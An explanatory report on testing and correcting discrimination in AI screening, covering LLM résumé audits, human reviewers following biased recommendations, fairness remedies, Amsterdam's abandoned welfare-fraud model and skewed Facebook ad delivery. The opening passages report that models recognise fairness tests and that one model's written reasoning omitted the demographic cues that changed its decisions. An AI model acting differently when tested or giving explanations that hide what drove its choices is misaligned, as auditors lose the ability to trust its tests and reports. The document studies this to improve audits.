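Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a ranking of identical résumés was for, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked these résumés as tied every time, but they did the same when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical content alone may explain the ties. To disguise the test, the researchers had the models rank résumés of varying quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

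Comparing a model's decisions is a better test for discrimination than reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Whether the screener picks good candidates

A model that shortlists every candidate will pass any paired test on names. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 on a 100-point scale, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. Most models in Chen and Xiao's study also advanced every candidate, so there was no difference in shortlisting to measure.

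An employer therefore has to test validity, which is whether the screener responds to qualifications that matter for the job and ignores everything else. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, accuracy depended on how many extra qualifications the stronger candidate had. With three extra qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate 99% of the time. With one, it did so 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so 50% or 59% of the time. Close cases probably matter most in practice, since many applicants for a popular job have similar records.

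When the model made an error, it usually refused to choose between the candidates rather than picking the weaker one. A refusal is safer than a wrong choice if a person then reviews the pair, but not if the software treats a refusal as a rejection. On anonymised real résumés, accuracy fell by a further 9 points on average.

The opposite check pairs equally qualified candidates, and the model should decline to choose between them. Most of the models picked one in more than 10% of pairs, sometimes giving "better formatting" as the reason when the formatting was much the same.

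The form of the answer also affects validity. Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no decisions did. But the same score can mean different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so an employer that switches models and keeps its old cut-off may change who gets through.

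These tests show that a model reads a résumé sensibly, but only later performance can show whether the people it selects do the job better.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

A paired test holds qualifications equal, so it cannot explain a gap among real applicants whose qualifications differ. Causal path analysis, which Yu and colleagues used on their artificial résumés, splits such a gap by how it arises. It estimates what the average score would be if some characteristics followed the pattern for men and others the pattern for women. The figures below are invented.

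| Gender | Education and experience | Name and home state | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | As for women | As for women | 60 |
| Man | As for women | As for women | 61 |
| Man | As for men | As for women | 64 |
| Man | As for women | As for men | 62 |
| Man | As for men | As for men | 66 |

The total effect of gender is 66 − 60 = 6 points. The direct effect is 61 − 60 = 1 point, because only gender changes between the first two rows. The effect through education and experience is 64 − 61 = 3 points if they change before the name and state, and 66 − 62 = 4 points if they change after. Yu and colleagues take the average, 3.5 points. The same calculation gives 1.5 points for the effect through name and state, and the three effects add up to 6 points.

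An employer might be able to justify the 3.5 points as job-related, but not the other 2.5. In 53 of the 120 cases that Yu and colleagues examined, both qualifications and proxies had significant effects, so a single figure for the gap would have combined the two effects. In another six, only the effect through name and state was significant. Attaching a photograph clearly increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, which is a reason to remove photographs before a model processes the file.

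The method is harder to check than a paired test. Nobody observes the mixed cases in the middle rows, so a statistical model has to estimate them. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a planted bias. Employers can use it to investigate a gap they have already found, but a paired test gives more direct evidence that a name changes decisions.

### Human review as a safeguard

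Many employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well such review works in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 American adults recruited online. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose and check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who rejected the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and only one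 from the other.

Participants first chose without help. They then saw balanced, moderately biased or completely biased recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants favoured White candidates |
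|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Completely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly, and completely biased ones only slightly less closely. Even those who said the recommendations were poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-White candidates. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

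Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status made choices that were up to 13 points less stereotyped. However, none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak support for using such tests as a remedy.

The experiment probably overstates how closely a professional recruiter would follow the software. The participants had little time and no stake in the outcome, and because the four main candidates were about equally good, they had little reason to reject its recommendation. The experiment does not show how often reviewers would accept a clearly worse candidate. But similar candidates are common in real hiring, and a small bias can decide which of them is chosen.

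In a Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough because people cannot adequately identify and correct bias in AI recommendations. Employers should therefore test both the software's recommendations and the shortlist that reviewers produce. They could also ask reviewers to record a choice before seeing the recommendation, since participants in a study by Wilson and colleagues treated the groups about equally when they saw no recommendation. The study did not test whether people would stick to their first choice after seeing one.

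### A test protocol for employers

The test should use the complete system as deployed, including the real prompt with its company description and job requirements, the same reasoning setting, and the same form of answer. If the software ranks applicants in batches, the test should too.

The files should come from past applications for the job, with identifying details removed. Every file should appear equally often with each group's names. Otherwise, differences between the files can distort the results. In one of their side tests, Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black-coded applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

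The test needs several sets of names because a name can suggest social class or foreign origin as well as race. If a gap disappears when the employer leaves out one name, the gap may be due more to that name than to race. Separate tests should vary other signals found in real files, such as a disability, a graduation year that reveals age, or membership of a community group. Without a name, Chen and Xiao's models identified the intended ethnic background from such details about 76% of the time, although the models' suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

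The number of pairs needed depends on how often matched applicants receive different answers. If that happens in 6% of pairs, as it did with GPT-3.5-turbo, an employer needs about 1,200 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap, and about 4,700 for a 1-point gap. Before trusting a result of "no difference", the employer should alter a known share of the recorded decisions and check that the analysis detects the change.

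The same run should include files with a required qualification removed, to test validity, and unchanged files submitted twice, to measure noise. If the model compares candidates, each set of candidates should be presented in every order, or in a balanced selection of orders if there are too many to test.

The employer should repeat the whole test whenever the model, prompt, cut-off or answer format changes. OpenAI's models first favoured White-coded names by 2.12 points, then favoured Black-coded names by 0.61 points, and then showed no significant gap, so an audit of one version is poor evidence about the next. Reusing some files makes the runs comparable, and adding new ones guards against the possibility that the model saw the old files in training.

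## Reducing discrimination and deciding whether to deploy

An operator who finds an unjustified gap between groups can change the target, the training data, the training procedure, the cut-off or the choice of model. Each remedy has drawbacks, and a correction that works on past cases can fail on new ones. This happened in Amsterdam, where the city abandoned a system for checking welfare applications after spending years trying to make it fair.

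### Remedies and what they cost

Choosing the right target comes first because no later step can repair a prediction of the wrong thing. The hospital software's racial gap shrank sharply in tests once its target included health as well as cost. A better target requires better measurement. For example, an employer that wants to predict job performance instead of managers' past choices has to wait until its recruits have done the job. More accurate predictions are no substitute for the right target. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fuster and colleagues, which found that machine learning can improve predictions in credit markets while widening the gaps between racial groups, because the gains are uneven.

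If the target is right but past decisions favoured one group, the operator can reweight the data, making some records count for more in training and others for less. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 150 of 500 applicants from group A and 75 of 500 equally qualified applicants from group B. The weight for each combination of group and outcome is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

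The numerator is the share of records that the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. For hired applicants from A, the weight is 0.5 × 0.225 / 0.15 = 0.75.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 150 | 0.75 | 112.5 |
| A, rejected | 350 | 1.107 | 387.5 |
| B, hired | 75 | 1.5 | 112.5 |
| B, rejected | 425 | 0.912 | 387.5 |

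Both groups now have a hiring rate of 112.5 / 500 = 22.5%. In the original example, this also neutralises the proxy, since the weighted rate is 22.5% in both the northern and southern districts. This works only because managers hired each group at the same rate in both districts.

Suppose instead that managers also preferred southerners. From A they hired 130 of 400 southerners and 20 of 100 northerners, and from B they hired 25 of 100 southerners and 50 of 400 northerners. The totals for each group are the same as before, so the weights are too. The weighted hiring rate is 26.9% in the south and 18.1% in the north, and a cut-off between the two again selects 80% of A and 20% of B. Reweighting removes the correlation between group and outcome across the whole dataset, but a proxy can still predict the outcome within each group. The method also assumes that the groups should have equal hiring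 rates. If one group were better qualified for the job, the weights would keep the model from learning that.

An operator can also make the gap part of what training minimises:

errors + λ × gap

Here λ is the weight that the operator puts on the gap. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of applicants and has a 12-point gap in selection rates, while another is wrong about 11% and has a 4-point gap. With λ at zero, training selects the first model. Once λ exceeds 0.01 / 0.08 = 0.125, it selects the second. This method acts on the model's decisions, so it can counteract proxies that reweighting misses, but it controls the gap only in the training data. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a comparison of group fairness methods that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020. She concluded that the methods do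 not always work as promised, and that the loss of predictive power depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

After training, the operator can set a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose that a cut-off of 0.7 selects 80% of qualified applicants from group A but only 65% of those from group B, and that lowering B's cut-off to 0.6 raises that share to 80%. If B has 300 qualified and 700 unqualified applicants, the employer selects 45 more qualified people. If the number of unqualified people selected from B also rises, from 84 to 140, precision for B (the share of those selected who are qualified) falls from 70% to 63%. This remedy is quick and needs no retraining, but the employer has to know each applicant's group when it decides. An applicant who scores 0.65 then gets an interview if they belong to B and a rejection if they belong to A. In the United States, a 1991 statute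 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

### Searching for an equally accurate model

Two equally accurate models can still treat groups differently, because they make different mistakes. For example, two models might each wrongly reject 100 of 1,000 applicants and make no other errors, so both are 90% accurate. The first rejects 20 qualified people from group A and 80 from group B, while the second rejects 50 from each.

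Models that are equally accurate can differ in how much they discriminate. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training includes random steps, such as which records the model learns from and in what order. A developer would get the least discriminatory of these models at the first attempt only by luck. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory one. The search matters in American law because a plaintiff can answer a firm's business justification by pointing to an alternative that serves the firm equally well with less disparate impact, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains.

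In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) took repeated samples of 3,000 records from three public datasets and trained 5,000 models on each sample, using three standard methods. The gap between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% across models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one method applied to mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

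Sceptics object that such a search has no natural end, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The operator can stop when

b × expected reduction ≤ c

Nobody knows the expected reduction in advance, so the method multiplies an upper limit on the chance of an improvement by an upper limit on its size. As a rough illustration, the chance that the 61st model is the best of 61 is 1 in 61. If the best gap so far is 5 points and the target is zero, the gap can shrink by at most 5 points, so the expected improvement is at most about 5 / 61 = 0.08 points. The method itself uses more cautious limits so that an operator can show a court, with a stated level of confidence, that further searching was not worth the cost. In the experiments, each new model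 after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent.

Real lenders may gain less than these experiments suggest, because they often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, and models trained on more data tend to vary less. The smallest gap found in a test may also be partly due to chance, so the operator should measure that model's gap again on records not used in the search.

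Most lenders search less thoroughly for fairer models. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators in American finance. Most of those who described a search relied on removing one feature at a time and retraining the model, which can miss proxies that overlap. A few described generating thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

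Deciding how much performance to give up for fairness regularly caused conflict. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another asked why a lender would let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a racial gap. Business executives usually made the final decision and could reject the fairer model. An operator can avoid some of this conflict by setting the performance loss it will accept before it starts searching for a fairer model, and by using the same limit it applies to ordinary deterioration.

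### Correcting a language model

An employer using a finished language model cannot reweight the model's training data, so it often starts by instructing the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero with simple prompts, but reached 15 percentage points with realistic prompts for some combinations of model, prompt and instruction. Every prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment cannot show how large the gaps would have been without one. But the results give employers good reason not to rely on an instruction just because it worked in a simplified test.

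Karvonen and Marks then tried editing the model's internal representation of race and gender. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran invented texts about White and Black people through the model, averaged the activations for each group, and used the difference to find a direction u along which activations vary with race. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes each set of activations v to

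v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the average position is 2 for Black-coded text and 6 for White-coded text, so b is 4. Activations at position 3 and at position 5 both move to 4, and the rest of the information in them stays the same. The researchers repeated this for gender and applied both edits at every layer and token.

In four open-weight models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the direction using unrelated texts. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, by 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which removed the component along the direction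 instead of moving it to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

MMLU does not measure whether a model still picks good candidates, so an employer would have to repeat its validity tests after the edit. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial services do not give their customers. Those customers can instead change the prompt or the answer format, or switch to another model.

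Newer models may not need the same correction. In tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap even without an anti-bias instruction, although some equally recent models still favoured one group. The models that favoured Black-coded names also tended to favour women, so an employer that corrects one gap should measure the other again. A correction can also uncover a gap where effects had cancelled each other out. In the few such cases that Yu and colleagues found, removing only the direct effect of race or gender would leave the two groups with different average scores.

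### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the applications with serious errors. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the history, based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

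The city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, and chose a type of model whose scores people can interpret. The city's data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

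In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for the project to end. It argued that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including year of birth, in response to the council's advice, but continued the project.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. As Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains, more than half of these cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. For its measure of fairness, the city chose the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model gave these results:

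| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city found these problems in a trial that had no consequences for applicants. It also checked its caseworkers, who made more mistakes against women and Dutch nationals.

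To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. They gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more among cases that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. The two groups then had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. But the model became less fair to full-time parents, and the gap widened between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

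In a live 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

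The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists had unusually good access. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that city staff ran the reporters' tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing. However, the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results, and Lighthouse Reports says that the model could not be compared directly with the caseworkers' screening because it had replaced that screening during the pilot.

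Both accounts of the bias could be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. This gap of 2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 3,500 people of each sex, more than four times as many as in the pilot.

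Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias changed direction. The weights may have suited the people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate in the past, but not the full range of new applicants.

The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to using caseworkers alone, though its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this choice also had unfair consequences. The Participation Council's Anke van der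 Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, but thought the city should have worked on the problems benefit recipients actually faced, such as rising living costs.

### Whether adjusting by group is itself discrimination

Correcting a gap usually requires information about group membership, and critics argue that using it is also discrimination. If Amsterdam changes the weight of a record because of nationality, some applicants will face or avoid an investigation because of that change. Many American lenders share this concern. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry did not think they could use demographics directly when building a model, even to reduce discrimination.

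Supporters of adjustment reply that the original model was not neutral either, because somebody chose its target, records and features. They argue that if an operator knows those choices disadvantage one group and has an equally useful alternative, keeping the old model is also a decision with racial consequences. In their view, the law should distinguish between judging an individual by race and checking whether a rule that applies to everyone is fair.

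The remedies differ in how directly they use the information:

| Remedy | Use of group membership |
|---|---|
| New target | To check the results |
| Choice among finished models | To compare their gaps |
| Reweighting or a training constraint | To train the model |
| Separate cut-offs | To decide each person's case |

Under any of the first three remedies, two people with identical files get the same decision, provided that the finished model does not take group membership as an input. Separate cut-offs can give them different decisions, so the objection is strongest there, and an operator should try the other remedies first. The operator still has to justify those remedies, because choosing a model for its effect on racial groups changes who succeeds.

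Many lenders keep demographic data from the people who build their models, but this causes problems too. One engineer described modellers who had to fix a model without being allowed to see the analysis that had found it unfair. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could use it, because running it 150 times might indirectly reveal demographic information. A strict limit would also prevent the kind of search that Hays and colleagues recommend. Some lenders now let one team build the best-performing model first and then analyse its disparate impact, which keeps the steps separate but lets the team see the results. It is uncertain how much lenders will invest in this, since the federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact from its main credit discrimination rule.

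### Whether equality can justify making people worse off

An operator can close a gap by helping the disadvantaged group, harming the other group, or both. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city could have closed this gap by sparing four in every 100 non-Dutch applicants a needless investigation. It could also have closed it by wrongly flagging four more in every 100 Dutch applicants, but that would have made nobody better off.

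Philosophers call the second approach levelling down. Its critics, most famously Derek Parfit, question whether a change that harms some people and benefits no one can be an improvement. The objection is especially strong in medicine, where equalising detection rates by missing more cancers in one group would cause more deaths.

Defenders of strict equality argue that being treated as an equal has value in itself, and that a public body should not impose more errors on a minority just because it can spare the majority. When everyone shares the burden of errors, there may also be more political pressure to reduce it, since officials find it easier to ignore mistakes that affect only a small or unpopular group. These arguments are more persuasive for inconveniences than for serious harms, and they depend on someone reducing the burden later.

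Many disputed cases involve redistribution rather than levelling down. If an employer has 100 interviews to offer, a place that one applicant loses goes to another. If investigators can handle only 50 cases a month, removing the flag from one application lets them investigate another. The dispute is then about whether the first allocation was fair, which the levelling-down objection does not settle.

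Operators should report every group's results before and after a correction, because a gap can shrink either when the worse-off group does better or when the favoured group does worse. The same applies to automated searches. Hays and colleagues minimise the difference in selection rates, which a model could reduce by rejecting more people from the favoured group without accepting anyone else. Where the number of places is not fixed, the operator can prevent this by requiring that no group's error rate rises above its starting level, and then look for better data or extra reviewers to help the worse-off group.

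### When to launch, pilot or withdraw

Some critics would prohibit certain systems however well they perform in tests. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that whether to stop using such systems altogether is a difficult question. She says that completely preventing algorithmic discrimination is almost impossible, and that people can only really establish it once it has occurred.

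If Weerts is right, an operator cannot make certainty a condition for launch. Amsterdam did something close to that. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project ended because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No trial of any size could meet that standard, and the caseworkers could not meet it either. A workable rule sets the largest acceptable gap in advance and takes the margin of error into account. With a limit of 3 points, for example:

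| Measured gap | Range | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ± 1.5 points | −0.5 to 2.5 | Launch, if the other conditions hold |
| 2 ± 3 points | −1 to 5 | Keep testing without consequences for applicants |
| 6 ± 2 points | 4 to 8 | Withdraw or correct |

The other conditions for launch are that the system does its job better than the existing process, that the test cases resemble the people it will assess, and that anyone it harms can get a mistake corrected. The operator also needs results for smaller groups and for characteristics that the correction did not target. Outside journalists found that Amsterdam's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

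A pilot should begin with the model scoring real cases while staff decide without seeing the scores. Reviewers then examine a random sample that includes people the model did not flag. If the operator corrects the model, the corrected version needs a trial on new cases, because a correction that works on the old cases may not work on new ones. Scores should affect people only after these steps, and only a limited number at first. Some cases should stay under the old process so that the operator can compare the two.

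The operator should withdraw the system if the gap clearly exceeds the limit and no correction works on new cases, or if the system has no advantage that could justify the risk. The operator should also withdraw the system if it cannot gather enough evidence to tell whether a serious gap exists. The power to stop the system should rest with someone whose budget and reputation do not depend on it.

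Withdrawing an AI system returns people to the earlier process, so that process needs the same tests. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

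## How advertising delivery skews both job offers and political messages

Employers can only screen people who apply, and many applicants first hear of a job through an advertisement. On a social network, the advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement, but the platform decides which of those people actually see it. This decision, known as delivery, depends on an auction that favours people the platform expects to respond. Political campaigns buy advertisements through the same auction, so it can keep job advertisements from people of one sex and campaign messages from the other party's voters.

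### How the auction works

The advertiser supplies the text, image and link, describes an audience, and sets a budget and a goal, such as clicks. Each time the platform has a free slot to show a user, it compares all the advertisements whose audience includes that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta uses on Facebook and its other services:

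total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Meta usually sets the bid itself, based on the advertiser's budget. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. It plays the same role as predicted likes and comments do in a feed. The quality score rates the advertisement's content. The advertisement with the highest total wins the slot.

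Suppose a garage advertises a mechanic's job to every adult in a city, with a bid of $2 per click and a quality score of 0.01. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. The advertisement scores 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 for a man and 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 for a woman. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to score anything from 0.04 to 0.08, the garage wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions, men receive three times as many impressions (displays of the advertisement) as women, although their predicted click rate is only 1.5 times as high.

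Competition can have the same effect when the predictions are equal. Suppose men and women are both 3% likely to click, but other companies bid more for women, so the best rival scores between 0.06 and 0.10 for them. The garage again wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women.

The arithmetic is no different if the two groups are supporters of two parties and the advertisement is for a candidate.

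### Job and housing advertisements

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested both causes by buying advertisements on Facebook. To test the effect of competition, they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. This fits an earlier suggestion by Lambrecht and colleagues that women cost more to reach.

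The researchers tested the effect of content by advertising 11 kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget, bidding strategy and target audience. Each job's advertisement had five versions with different pictures. Because all the advertisements faced the same competition, differences between their audiences had to come from the content and the platform's response to it.

Facebook reported the sex and location of the people each ad reached, but not their race. The researchers therefore uploaded voter records from North Carolina, taking white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so that a person's location revealed their race. About 10% of deliveries fell outside these regions, so they had to leave these out of the racial breakdown.

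The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75% Black. The audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to 72% Black, depending on the property and how the advertisement described it.

The skew did not depend on how people reacted to these particular advertisements. Ali and colleagues made pictures with stereotypically male or female subjects 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the file still contained the image. When they targeted all American users, men made up 58% of the audience for the "male" squares and 44% for the "female" ones. Facebook's software had evidently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

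Such predictions can be useful. An advertisement for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, and one for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, which many users might regard as good service. But a person who never sees a job advertisement may lose a chance to apply, even if they are interested in work that few others in their group want. ProPublica found that some advertisers were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even when they tried. The skew was direct misalignment for these advertisers, but closer to social misalignment for Facebook, whose system was finding people likely to respond, as intended.

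The study covers only the researchers' own advertisements, so its percentages do not describe job advertising on Facebook in general. It does show that neutral targeting is not enough to produce a balanced audience.

### The price of reaching the other side

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent about $13,700 on a second set of experiments in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019; final version 2021). They ran advertisements for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, copied mostly from the real campaigns, alongside neutral ones that encouraged people to vote. When all three had the same target audience of registered Democrats and Republicans, Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders advertisement, 39% of those who saw the Trump one and 47% of those who saw the neutral one.

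The researchers then targeted users whom Facebook had classified as conservative or liberal. They set the ads to maximise reach instead of clicks and limited each person to one showing a week, which pushed the system to deliver the ads across the whole audience. The table gives the first day's results for conservatives.

| Advertisement | Conservatives reached | Price per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
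| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 |

The Sanders advertisement cost 40% more than the Trump one to show to the same conservative audience, while the Trump advertisement cost more to show to liberals. After a week, the Trump advertisement had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders one 17,964. Reaching the first 1,000 conservatives with the Sanders advertisement cost about $10, but once it had reached 10,000, reaching another 1,000 cost about $37.

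To find out whether users' reactions caused the difference, the researchers ran three identical advertisements about registering to vote. Everyone who clicked arrived at the same public information site, but each advertisement gave Facebook's automatic checker a different page, from the Trump campaign, the Sanders campaign or a neutral site. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much when Facebook associated the advertisement with Sanders rather than Trump. Two candidates with the same message on a local issue could therefore pay different prices because of the pages they link to.

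The pattern did not hold among people who had donated to political campaigns, where the three advertisements reached similar shares of each party. Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook may have known too little about these users to predict their interest, but they did not test this.

The higher price narrows what each side sees, especially from campaigns with little money. Limits on targeting do not solve this, because a campaign that chooses a broad audience leaves more of the selection to the platform. It is less clear whether the narrowing increases polarisation. The experiments measured who saw the advertisements, not how anyone felt afterwards. Ali and colleagues also cite research by Bail and colleagues in which exposure to opposing politicians appeared to increase partisanship. Delivering every message evenly might therefore give voters a fuller choice without making them warmer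 towards the other party.

### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case at once. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see a housing advertisement with those who could have seen it.

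The baseline is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's services in the past 30 days. People who see more advertisements count for more. If e is a group's share of this baseline and d its share of the advertisement's impressions, then

variance = ½ × Σ |e − d|

where the sum runs over the groups. For the garage, with a baseline of 50% men and impressions that are 75% men, the variance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 25%. A quarter of the impressions would have to move from men to women to match the baseline.

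While a housing advertisement is running, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures how far the sex and race of its audience differ from the baseline, then applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the bid to bring delivery closer to that baseline. The software that chooses whether to raise or lower the bid receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement for the whole audience, but not the user's sex or race. For the measurement, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from their surnames and postcodes using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

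If the garage's advertisement fell under the system, there would be two ways to equalise its scores. Raising the bid for women from $2 to $3 would lift their score to 0.07, and the garage would win 75% of the auctions for each sex. Cutting the bid for men to $1.33 would lower their score to 0.05, and the garage would win only 25% for each. Both remove the variance, but the first costs more and the second shows the advertisement to men less often without showing it to women more often.

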